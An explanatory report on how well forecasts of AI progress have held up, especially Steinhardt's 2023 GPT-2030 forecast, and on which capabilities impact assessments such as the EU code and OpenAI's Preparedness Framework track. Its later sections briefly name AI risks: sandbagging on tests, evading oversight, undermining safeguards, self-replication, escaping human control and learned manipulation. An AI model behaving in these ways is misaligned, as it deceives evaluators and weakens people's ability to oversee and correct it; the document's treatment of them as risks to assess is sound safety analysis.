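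| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguable |

In mathematics, several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad, and AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions. But critics told Cotra that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write a paper on its own.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of completed tasks alone is weaker evidence of faster progress, because her probabilities imply five by the end of December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2), and between two and four were done by mid-August. She also acknowledges that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

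Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) raised a forecast of METR's 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 from 24 hours to over 100. In February, METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so this estimate was weak evidence for such a large revision. The revision relied more on results for individual tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours.

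Cotra's revenue forecast may be too low for the second year in a row. In January, she gave a median forecast in Planned Obsolescence of $110 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026. Anthropic's revenue alone had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, and OpenAI's was near $70 billion, according to Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

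### Why the forecasts missed

A few dozen people explained their answers in the AI Digest survey. For Cybench, a hacking test, many reasoned from how hard the tasks looked rather than extrapolating from past scores. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on such a test for fear of scrutiny.

An outdated starting point explains about half of the revenue error. The survey gave a starting total of $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but the true total for December was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting total, and the same growth from the correct one would have given about $22 billion. The rest of the error arose because forecasters underestimated growth, as revenue rose almost fivefold in a year.

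Some errors came from the tests themselves. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in 2026 and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, which may be why scores stopped short of the forecast 88%.

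Loose wording can also make a doubtful forecast look correct. The State of AI Report (2026) claims success for its prediction that a Chinese laboratory would overtake American ones on a major leaderboard. Kimi K3 had led one leaderboard for web development, but the report notes that this did not mean leading overall.

Definitions matter even more in long-range forecasts. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, the institute also revised a report after critics objected to how it had presented one of its panel's answers. Panellists had predicted how the panel would later judge AI progress, rather than giving their own probability for each scenario.

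A shortage of data explains errors about biological risk or productivity better than errors about revenue, which companies measure closely. Estimates of how much AI speeds up programming range from 1.04 times in a METR study to 4 times in a survey of Anthropic's staff, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasters can't extend a trend when its present value is so uncertain. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) note in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that economic forecasters also have to predict both what models can do and how quickly people will adopt them.

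Forecasts looked more accurate for benchmarks than for real-world outcomes partly because a benchmark score can't exceed 100%, which limits how wrong a forecast can be, while revenue has no such limit. As a share of the actual gain, the Cybench forecast was nearly as poor as the revenue forecast. Respondents expected 57% of the gain that occurred on Cybench and 44% of the gain in revenue.

### Can AI models forecast AI progress?

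AI models have become good at forecasting in general. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compares models with people on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models had better Brier scores than the crowd but did worse than a group of expert forecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a company founder makes a stronger claim, that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Such stories are weak evidence, because people whose systems lost money have less reason to tell theirs.

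Models seem worse at forecasting scientific advances, including advances in AI. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on events after their training data ended. When asked whether a given advance would happen, no model was right more than 53% of the time. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The models were much better at choosing which of four methods would lead to an advance, and GPT-5.4 got 79% of those questions right.

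All six models predicted dates that were too late, with median errors from four months to more than two years. Part of this error comes from the test's design, because every date question concerned an advance that had already happened by March 2026. A forecaster who sensibly allowed for later dates would therefore look too pessimistic. A question about the future avoids this problem. In April 2026, when the best score on OSWorld-Verified was 79.6%, the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that score in May, earlier than any of them had predicted.

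People and GPT-4o used the same background material to judge whether each of 100 possible advances in AI would happen. People were right 73% of the time and GPT-4o 52.5%. Many of the events had already occurred when the participants answered. They were told to skip any they recognised, but some may have remembered more than they realised. GPT-4o was the only model in this comparison, and it was about two years old by then.

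## How has a detailed 2023 forecast of the models of 2030 held up?

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt (2023) forecast the abilities of a whole system, whereas most forecasters predict a single score. By November 2026, AI models had reached gold-medal standard in competition mathematics, about three years before the date he cited. They could also complete some tasks that take people a working week, though not reliably. Training compute appears to be growing faster than his forecast requires. His most striking estimates, of how much work and learning many copies of a model could do, are much harder to check.

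### The system he described

Steinhardt published the forecast in June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release, and called his hypothetical model GPT2030. He based the forecast on scaling laws, past progress on benchmarks, projections of compute and data, and measurements of how fast existing models produced text.

| Property | Central forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics, and possibly at protein engineering | None given |
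| Speed | 5 times human thinking speed | 0.5 to 20 times |
| Copies | Enough computing power for 1.8 million human-years of work | 0.4 to 10 million |
| Shared learning | 2,500 human-years of learning a day | None given |
| Modalities | Images, and possibly unfamiliar data such as molecular structures | None given |

The ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so he expected the true value to fall outside each one about half the time. He added that they were probably too narrow.

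He defined "superhuman" most carefully for mathematics. He gave a 50% chance that, if GPT2030 and the mathematics faculty of the University of California, San Diego were given the same five random theorems from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*, GPT2030 would prove more of them than the median faculty member, and do so faster.

He also expected the model to have limits. His "very rough" guess was that it could do several days' worth of human work before someone had to reset or redirect it. He gave a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a scale-model Ferrari on its own.

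### How training compute becomes years of work

A company that has just trained a model still has the chips it used, and can run many copies of the model on them. To estimate how many, Steinhardt counted forward passes. In a forward pass, the network processes its input once and produces one token, which takes about 2 × N operations for a model with N parameters. Training on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the same compute would pay for

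6 × N × D / (2 × N) = 3 × D forward passes.

The model's size cancels out, leaving only the amount of training data. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute equals 900 billion forward passes. Steinhardt put human thinking at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens. At that rate, GPT-3's training compute equals 1.8 billion minutes of thought, or about 3,400 years of thinking around the clock. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would need more than four times as long.

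The table shows how he scaled this up to 2030.

| Step | Calculation | Human-years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 900 billion passes at 500 a minute | 3,400 |
| Raise compute to 10²⁸ FLOP | Multiply by √33,000 ≈ 180 | 620,000 |
| Correct for GPT-3's size | Multiply by 4 | 2.5 million |
| Allow for limited data | Use 100 in place of 180 | 1.4 million (he gives 1.8 million) |

The 10²⁸ FLOP figure lies between a projection of 4.7 × 10²⁸, based on over 500 earlier models, and a Metaculus estimate of 2.3 × 10²⁷. It is about 33,000 times GPT-3's training compute. If developers split the extra compute evenly between model size and data, each grows by the square root of 33,000, or about 180-fold. The factor of 4 corrects for GPT-3 being about four times too large for its compute. A better-proportioned model would have used four times the data.

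The adjustment for limited data relies most on judgment. If developers could use only high-quality text, their datasets might grow just 8-fold by 2030. But if models wrote their own training text, the ratio of training compute to the compute for a forward pass could grow 300-fold. A model might write 32 chains of reasoning and train on five of them. Each useful chain would take as much compute as 8.4 forward passes (2 + 32/5), compared with the usual 3. Steinhardt settled on 100-fold.

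These steps give about 1.4 million (3,400 × 4 × 100), not his final figure of 1.8 million, which would require growth of about 130-fold. The difference is small compared with his range of 0.4 to 10 million.

The choice of human thinking speed matters more. The figure of 380 words a minute measures thought as people experience it, in fragments. The same source gives a rate of about 4,200 words a minute when researchers expand those fragments into full sentences. At that rate, 1.8 million years falls to about 160,000, and a model at "5 times human speed" would think at slightly under half human speed. But people write code far more slowly than 380 words a minute, so a model's output can represent much more human time than the formula gives. Steinhardt acknowledged that words per minute was not a like-for-like comparison.

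### Trading copies for speed

At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies could each do a year's work in 2.4 months. It would take about 40 million people working ordinary hours to do as much in that time.

The company could also run fewer copies at a higher speed by spreading each one over more chips. Each chip then has less to calculate, but the chips spend more of their time exchanging data. By Steinhardt's rule, a company can replace k³ copies with one copy that runs k² times faster, but total output falls by a factor of k. With k = 5, one copy at 125 times human speed replaces 125 copies at 5 times human speed, and total output falls to a fifth.

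Applying the rule to all 1.8 million copies gives 14,400 faster ones, each doing a year's work in about three days. The forecast originally gave 360,000 because it divided the number of copies by 5, when the rule requires dividing by 125. The researcher Tom Davidson pointed out that running 360,000 copies at that speed would take more computing power than running the original 1.8 million.

Faster copies are useful for jobs in which each step depends on the one before, such as a long proof, but wasteful for jobs that a company can divide up, such as checking a million files for security flaws.

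### A million copies learning at once

Copies of a model have identical weights. If each copy learns something different, a central server can average the changes to their weights and send the result to all of them. Steinhardt used two methods to estimate that a million copies could learn this way at human speed.

One estimate starts from compute. If the chips could do 1.8 million years of work in the time the training run took, and that was less than 1.2 years, they could run at least 1.5 million copies of the model at once. The other starts from demand. ChatGPT had about 13 million daily users in January 2023, and a few minutes of text for each comes to roughly 50,000 days of human-speed output per day. Twenty times as much use would give a million days of experience every day, or about 2,700 years, which the forecast rounds down to 2,500.

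This number measures experience, and a model could learn much less from that experience than a person would. People look for gaps in their knowledge and pursue a subject for years, whereas a million chatbot conversations contain many near-identical questions, mostly on subjects where users already expect a good answer.

### Mathematics and programming

In 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus was that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2028. In this contest, the world's best school-age mathematicians have to write full proofs for six hard problems.

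| Year | Best AI result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Four of six problems, silver standard | Two to three days of computing |
| 2025 | 35 of 42 points, gold standard | Within the 4.5-hour sessions |
| 2026 | 42 of 42 points | A set time limit after the human contest |

Google DeepMind's 2025 result came from a version of its Gemini model and was officially graded, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI reached the same score with a model without tools or internet access, according to a company researcher quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs. The contest's president cautioned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped,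 AFP (2025) reported.

In 2026, the Chinese company RedNote announced the first perfect score by an AI model at the maths Olympiad, according to *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Huawei announced one too. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks (The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*). Press reports also credited models from OpenAI, Anthropic and two other companies with perfect scores, but these are weaker evidence than the officially graded results because they came from an investor's private test marked by AI agents (Jurnalul, *Premieră mondială*, 2026).

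Gold therefore came about three years before the median date. It's less clear how the Metaculus question should resolve, because the one Steinhardt seems to have cited is now titled *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (Metaculus, 2021), and neither Gemini nor OpenAI's model is open-source. RedNote has promised to release its model but hasn't given a date.

An Olympiad result also doesn't show whether models pass Steinhardt's own test. Olympiad problems have short solutions that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours, whereas a theorem in a journal may depend on a large body of earlier work. But AI agents have since settled open questions, according to Ajeya Cotra, and this makes his 50% estimate look too low.

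For programming, Steinhardt cited a median date of 2027 for a score of 80% on APPS, a set of coding problems on which a leading system scored about 26% at the time. He thought a system with that score would outperform all but the very best humans. Contest results are consistent with his forecast. Gemini reached gold-medal level at the 2025 world finals for university programming teams and solved a problem that no team had solved, according to *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025).

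In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, qumeric (2022) asked Metaculus users when an AI would win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the main programming contest for school students. The 41 forecasters' combined prediction was 28 November 2025, but this question also resolved early, by almost ten months.

These contests have precise instructions and automatic tests, so they are better evidence for Steinhardt's prediction about coding problems than for superhuman skill at everyday software development.

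In 2023, some researchers doubted that models would become superhuman at all. They pointed to experiments in which transformers, the type of network behind GPT-4, learned shortcuts instead of general procedures, and argued that more data and compute would not fix this. Others replied that seven years left plenty of time for better methods. Developers have since changed their methods, above all by using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. The results support Steinhardt's forecast of mathematical skill, but they don't show that scaling up the models of 2023 would have been enough.

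### Speed, compute and the number of copies

In April 2023, GPT-4 produced about 370 words a minute, almost exactly Steinhardt's figure for human thought. According to tracking by the researcher Fabien Roger, a version released that November ran at about 3,000 tokens a minute, six times the human rate, but later slowed to about 1,200. GPT-4's speed had briefly passed the central forecast within six months.

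Raw speed has since become less informative because models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The time to finish a task is a better measure. METR finds that models finish tasks several times faster than people, which fits the forecast of five times.

His forecast for training compute looks low. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so compute would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year to reach 10²⁸ by the start of 2030. Compute for the largest models has recently grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would reach 10²⁸ around the start of 2027.

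Chip supply seems unlikely to keep training compute in 2030 below Steinhardt's central figure. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* projects that chipmakers could supply enough chips for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, with a range of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. Funding may limit growth sooner. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum analysis, estimates that the largest training systems of 2028, if companies build them, could train models with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If spending stops rising after that, growth in training compute would slow to about 1.4 times a year. Even then, compute in 2030 would be about ten times Steinhardt's central figure.

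Nobody outside the companies can check the forecast of 1.8 million years of work. The number of forward passes is three times the number of training tokens, so the forecast implies a training set of about 160 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning raises that ratio because models generate many attempts during training, much as in the forecast's example with 32 chains of reasoning. The estimate is only a lower limit on what a company could run, since the company can buy more chips to serve its customers.

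Shared learning already happens during reinforcement learning, when many copies attempt problems and a single update to the weights combines what worked. In Steinhardt's more ambitious example, ChatGPT would learn from millions of users and pass the lessons to every copy within hours. No one has published a measure of how much models learn from their users in a day, so this part of the forecast can't be scored.

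### Several days of unaided work

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time-horizon measurements in November 2026 with much longer tasks. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. Steinhardt forecast that models would complete tasks that take a person several days by 2030. On its face, this has happened more than three years early.

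But METR's best-known horizons are for a 50% success rate, and few managers would let an employee work unsupervised for a week at that rate. If success falls with task length as it did in METR's earlier data, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of about 8 hours, or one working day, at 80%.

The models also did badly on work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

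The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even the results on well-defined tasks overstate what models can do at work. He finds much shorter horizons in data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend. Company data are biased because staff choose which jobs to hand over. But Steinhardt was forecasting how long a model could work before it needed help, and internal use is closer to that than a benchmark is.

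### The score so far

| Claim | Evidence by November 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold (median 2028) | Gold standard in 2025, full marks in 2026 | About three years early |
| Superhuman coding | Gold-level results in student contests | Ahead of schedule on contest problems, unclear elsewhere |
| 5 times human speed | Several times faster on completed tasks | Probably met |
| 10²⁸ FLOP by 2030 | Recent growth would reach it around early 2027 | Probably too low |
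| Several days of unaided work | About a week on well-defined tasks, less at high reliability | Partly met |
| 1.8 million years of work | Depends on unpublished training data | Cannot be judged |
| 2,500 years of learning a day | Copies share learning in training, at an unknown rate | Cannot be judged |
| Assembling a model car (40%) | Early tests in simulation | Too early to judge |

Steinhardt expected physical skills to come last. Data from robots cost much more to collect than text, and evolution has made people very good at handling objects, so models have a higher standard to meet. The limited evidence so far is consistent with this, as standard tests with a simulated robot have only just begun. He gave the car a probability of 40%, so the outcome in 2030 alone will be weak evidence of how well he forecasts.

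### Would such models arrive before 2030?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, thought the forecast was good but that its dates were too late. He argued that if GPT2030 would massively speed up AI research, the models of 2027 should already speed it up substantially, so GPT2030's abilities would arrive before 2030.

The best evidence on how fast models are improving comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause. If progress continued at double the old pace, advances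 otherwise due by the end of 2030 would arrive around the end of 2028.

The finding supports Kokotajlo, but there are serious reasons to doubt it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. The measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and rarely contributed on its own.

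The size of the effect surprised people who follow the subject closely. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Faster research can't explain the Olympiad result, though. Models reached gold standard in July 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured, so that forecast was too cautious even at the older pace of progress. Faster research also wouldn't bring forward every part of GPT2030 equally. Better algorithms can improve a model's skills within months, but the number of copies a company can run also depends on chip factories and power stations, which take years to build.

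Kokotajlo also doubted that models would stall after several days of work. He predicted that once a model could work reliably for a day across many different tasks, the underlying skills would generalise, and it would very quickly learn to work for weeks, months and then indefinitely.

Growth in time horizons looks steady so far. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A horizon of one 40-hour week for GPT-6 Astra, seven months later, implies a doubling time of about four months. Faisal gives 3.6 months for the updated trend. Both figures are close to the four months that earlier measurements suggested, although METR changed its tasks in between. A rapid jump to unlimited horizons would have produced much shorter doubling times.

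This is weak evidence against Kokotajlo, because models haven't clearly met his condition. They reach a full day at 80% reliability only by the rough estimate above, and they still fail at judgment tasks, so they don't yet work reliably across many kinds of task.

Models may also need regular check-ins with people, however long their time horizons become. An employee who could work alone for a year still reports to a manager every few days, because plans change and the two can come to understand the goal differently. METR's tasks have fixed instructions, so they can't measure how often models would need to check in.

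## Which abilities should an impact assessment cover?

An impact assessment should cover the abilities that a large harm or benefit depends on. Assessors can find them by working backwards from an effect, by looking at a model's training data, or by going through the tasks people are paid to do. Official bodies and companies mostly work backwards, almost entirely from harms. They agree on listing weapons and hacking but not persuasion, which the EU treats as a leading risk and OpenAI stopped tracking in 2025.

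### Working backwards from an effect

The assessor picks a harm or benefit, lists the steps that lead to it and asks what ability each step needs. This is close to what *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls risk modelling, which means setting out the pathways by which a risk could become real harm. The chapter covers large-scale risks in the EU's code.

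The method works equally well for benefits. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reported that patients with Raynaud's have unusually viscous blood, but the two groups didn't cite each other. Suppose a hospital wants a model to search all published papers for such links involving any approved drug.

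| Step | Ability needed | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Read the papers | Extract claims from text, tables, charts and microscope images | Compare its claims with those that experts extract |
| Judge each claim | Spot small samples, missing controls and errors | Ask which findings will hold up when other laboratories repeat them |
| Link the claims | Combine findings from separate fields | Give it only the papers that preceded a known discovery |
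| Rank the drugs | Estimate each drug's chance of working | Compare its probabilities with laboratory results |
| Test the best ones in cells | Plan experiments and perhaps control equipment | Measure how many experiments give a usable result |
| Run a trial in patients | Mostly outside the model's control | None |

The test for linking claims needs a discovery made after the model's training data ends, or the model may simply remember the answer.

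A rough calculation shows which of these abilities matters most. Suppose 20 of 2,000 approved drugs would work against the disease in cells. A model correctly picks 80% of those 20 and wrongly picks 5% of the rest. The laboratory can test 50 drugs a month.

| Model | Good drugs picked | False leads | Share of picks that work | Months of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 16 | 99 | 14% | 2.3 |
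| Picks 90% of good drugs | 18 | 99 | 15% | 2.3 |
| Wrongly picks 2.5% of the rest | 16 | 50 | 24% | 1.3 |

Testing all 2,000 drugs would take 40 months, so even the first model saves more than three years. Further improvement saves the laboratory the most time if it makes the model better at rejecting false leads, which depends on judging claims. An assessor who tested only the model's knowledge of biology would miss this improvement. A hospital that cared more about not overlooking a treatment would prefer the model that finds two more good drugs, so which abilities to assess also depends on what the user values.

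Working backwards finds only the routes someone has thought of. A model trained on molecular structures might predict which drugs bind to the relevant protein without reading any papers, and most of the table would then be irrelevant.

### Starting from the training data

An assessor can instead ask what a model would have to learn to predict its training data well, and whether people have that skill. To predict network traffic, for instance, a model would have to learn what normal activity looks like on many networks. It might then be unusually good at spotting intruders, or at disguising an intrusion as normal activity.

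Steinhardt applied this kind of reasoning to conversations in his forecast for 2030. Con artists are good at deceiving people partly because they have practised on hundreds of victims. A model that talks to a million people for an hour each gets about 114 years of conversation, and if it learned from the results, it could become much better at manipulation than any person.

A transcript may not show whether someone changed their mind, but a developer who rewards a model for keeping users talking or closing sales gives it feedback that the transcript lacks. The assessor therefore needs to know what the training rewards as well as what data it uses. Outsiders can seldom find out either, and this method also suggests many abilities that the model turns out not to have. It is most useful for deciding which unusual abilities to test for.

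### Starting from paid work

Assessors who study a model's effect on jobs usually start from lists of tasks. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database describes the tasks in more than 900 occupations, and an assessor can ask which of those tasks a model could do or speed up.

A hypothetical clinic administrator spends 24 hours a week on letters and records and 16 hours on the telephone. If a model makes the written work five times faster, that work takes 4.8 hours and the whole job takes 20.8 hours instead of 40. Even a model that did the written work instantly would leave 16 hours of calls. The next ability to assess is therefore live speech, which a text benchmark doesn't measure.

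Task lists describe existing jobs, so they omit work that no person could do, such as reading every paper ever published about a disease. Official databases also leave out the tasks involved in fraud. An assessment based on these lists would suit a ministry planning retraining schemes, but it would miss much of what worries a security agency and some of AI's largest benefits.

### Steinhardt's three conditions

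These methods can produce a very long list of possible uses. Steinhardt narrowed it with three conditions for the tasks that a model like GPT2030 would affect most:

- The task uses skills at which the model is strong relative to people.
- It needs only outside data that someone can collect quickly, without costly physical experiments.
- People can split it in advance into parts that the model does reliably, or software can check the results and so steer the model.

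Mathematics meets all three conditions, because models are already strong at it, proofs need no experiments, and software can check a proof written in a formal language. Steinhardt counted only about 3,000 mathematicians in the United States and calculated that copies of GPT2030 could do ten times their annual work every few days. He concluded that it could automate almost all mathematics research. This seems too strong, because no software can check whether a question is interesting, so the third condition covers proving theorems much better than choosing which ones are worth proving.

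Laboratory biology meets the conditions only in part.

| Condition | Mathematics | Testing drugs in cells |
|---|---|---|
| Strong relative to people | Yes, at proofs | Yes at reading and planning, much less at handling equipment |
| Data come quickly | Needs almost none | No, since cells take days or weeks to grow and respond |
| Reliable parts or automatic checks | Yes for formal proofs, no for choosing questions | Instruments can measure a response, but people must judge whether it is an error |

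Suppose each round of experiments takes one week of planning and analysis and five weeks in the laboratory, and a project needs six rounds, or 36 weeks. A model that does the planning and analysis instantly would cut the project to 30 weeks. A model that works no faster than people but chooses experiments well enough to finish in three rounds would cut it to 18. For laboratory science, an assessor should therefore test how well a model chooses experiments before testing how fast it does the planning and analysis.

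Steinhardt applied the same conditions to other work. He expected much of social science to speed up, because many studies consist largely of finding and labelling data. In machine-learning research, he thought models would run experiments and write up the results while people chose the questions. Hacking meets the third condition in two ways, since people can divide a search for security flaws into separate checks and can easily tell whether a break-in worked. A model needs some interaction with its targets, but it can practise on open-source code first.

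The conditions predict where a model will do a great deal of skilled work, which is only one source of impact. An ordinary person can write spam and fake reviews, which do harm because they are cheap to produce. The conditions also assume that the model does what people ask. Daniel Kokotajlo criticised Steinhardt's forecast for leaving out misalignment, the possibility that a model may pursue aims its developers didn't intend. An assessor has to consider low-skill harms and misalignment separately from the conditions.

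### What the EU code requires

Samwald and colleagues list 14 capabilities as possible sources of large-scale risk and make clear that the list is incomplete. They fall into three rough groups:

- Some can do harm directly: hacking, helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, manipulating or deceiving people, and seriously infringing fundamental rights.
- Some make a model harder to control: working autonomously, learning new tasks, planning far ahead, reasoning about itself, evading oversight, replicating or improving itself, and automating AI research.
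- Some widen what a model can act on: using tools, controlling physical systems and processing several kinds of data.

The last item is "capabilities to process multiple modalities (e.g. text, images, audio, video, and further modalities)". "Further modalities" could include genomes or network traffic, though the code doesn't describe what skills such data might give a model. Companies must also test a model in the modalities relevant to each risk. For example, if showing the model a photograph of a failed experiment would help someone make a weapon, testing it with text questions alone is not enough.

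The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of the kinds above, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

For each risk with these tiers, a company has to forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and use surveys or forecasts made jointly with other companies. It also has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a company whose best model is at the second of four hacking tiers might give a 60% chance of reaching the third by the end of 2027.

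Companies must also describe how they plan to develop a model over the next six months and how later versions may differ in their abilities. They send their unredacted frameworks to the EU's AI Office. This duty doesn't require anyone to score the forecasts afterwards, although companies must consider how accurate similar assessments have been when they set safety margins. Scoring would be easy to add and would show which companies' forecast dates are reliable.

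Few companies face these duties. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the chapter's drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

### What OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins with criteria for choosing abilities. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if the risk it creates meets all five:

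- There is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure abilities that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- The harm would be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The outcome is new, in that nobody could achieve it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- People feel the harm immediately, or cannot feasibly repair it.

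Three abilities met the criteria, and OpenAI set two thresholds for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
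| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Acts as a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months |

A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development. Most of these thresholds describe what a person or a model can do in the real world, so no benchmark score can establish whether a model has crossed one.

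The choice of baseline matters too. For biology, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model with the previous one, ten small improvements in a row could add up to a dangerous one without any of them standing out.

OpenAI also studies five abilities that don't yet meet the criteria: long-range autonomy, replication and survival without human help, undermining safeguards, help with nuclear or radiological threats, and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test). Sandbagging affects every other entry, because a test for an ability is useless if the model hides that ability.

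OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level, which it did in cybersecurity. Steinhardt's conditions would suggest that hacking would reach this level before other abilities, as it did, although one case proves little. OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt development of such a model until it had specified suitable safeguards, but the framework specified none for that level. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August, after concluding that Astra might have reached the threshold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. If OpenAI had accurately forecast when a model would cross the threshold,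 it would have had time to write those safeguards beforehand.

### Where the lists agree and what they leave out

Other companies' lists overlap with OpenAI's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 set thresholds for AI research and weapons, and listed hacking as an ability to monitor. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covered weapons, hacking, AI research and harmful manipulation, and also discussed models that might undermine human control.

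The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers more than weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. It also covers unreliable systems, crime using AI-generated content, effects on jobs, and threats to human autonomy, such as people relying on AI so much that their own judgement weakens.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025 to help governments plan for education and work. The indicators rate AI on nine scales: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, and the highest corresponds to human ability.

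| Ability or effect | EU code | OpenAI, 2025 | Safety report | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Always assessed | Tracked | Covered | No scale |
| Hacking | Always assessed | Tracked | Covered | No scale |
| Escaping human control | Always assessed | Under study | Covered | No scale |
| Manipulation | Always assessed | Handled elsewhere | Covered | No scale |
| Vision and physical skills | Listed as possible sources of risk | No category | Described as capabilities | Several scales |
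| Effects on work | "Economic security" is an example | No category | Covered | Main purpose |

The agreement on weapons and hacking is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people and ideas shaped more than one list. Yoshua Bengio led the safety report and helped lead the drafting of the EU code. OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's framework. The lists might therefore overlook the same abilities.

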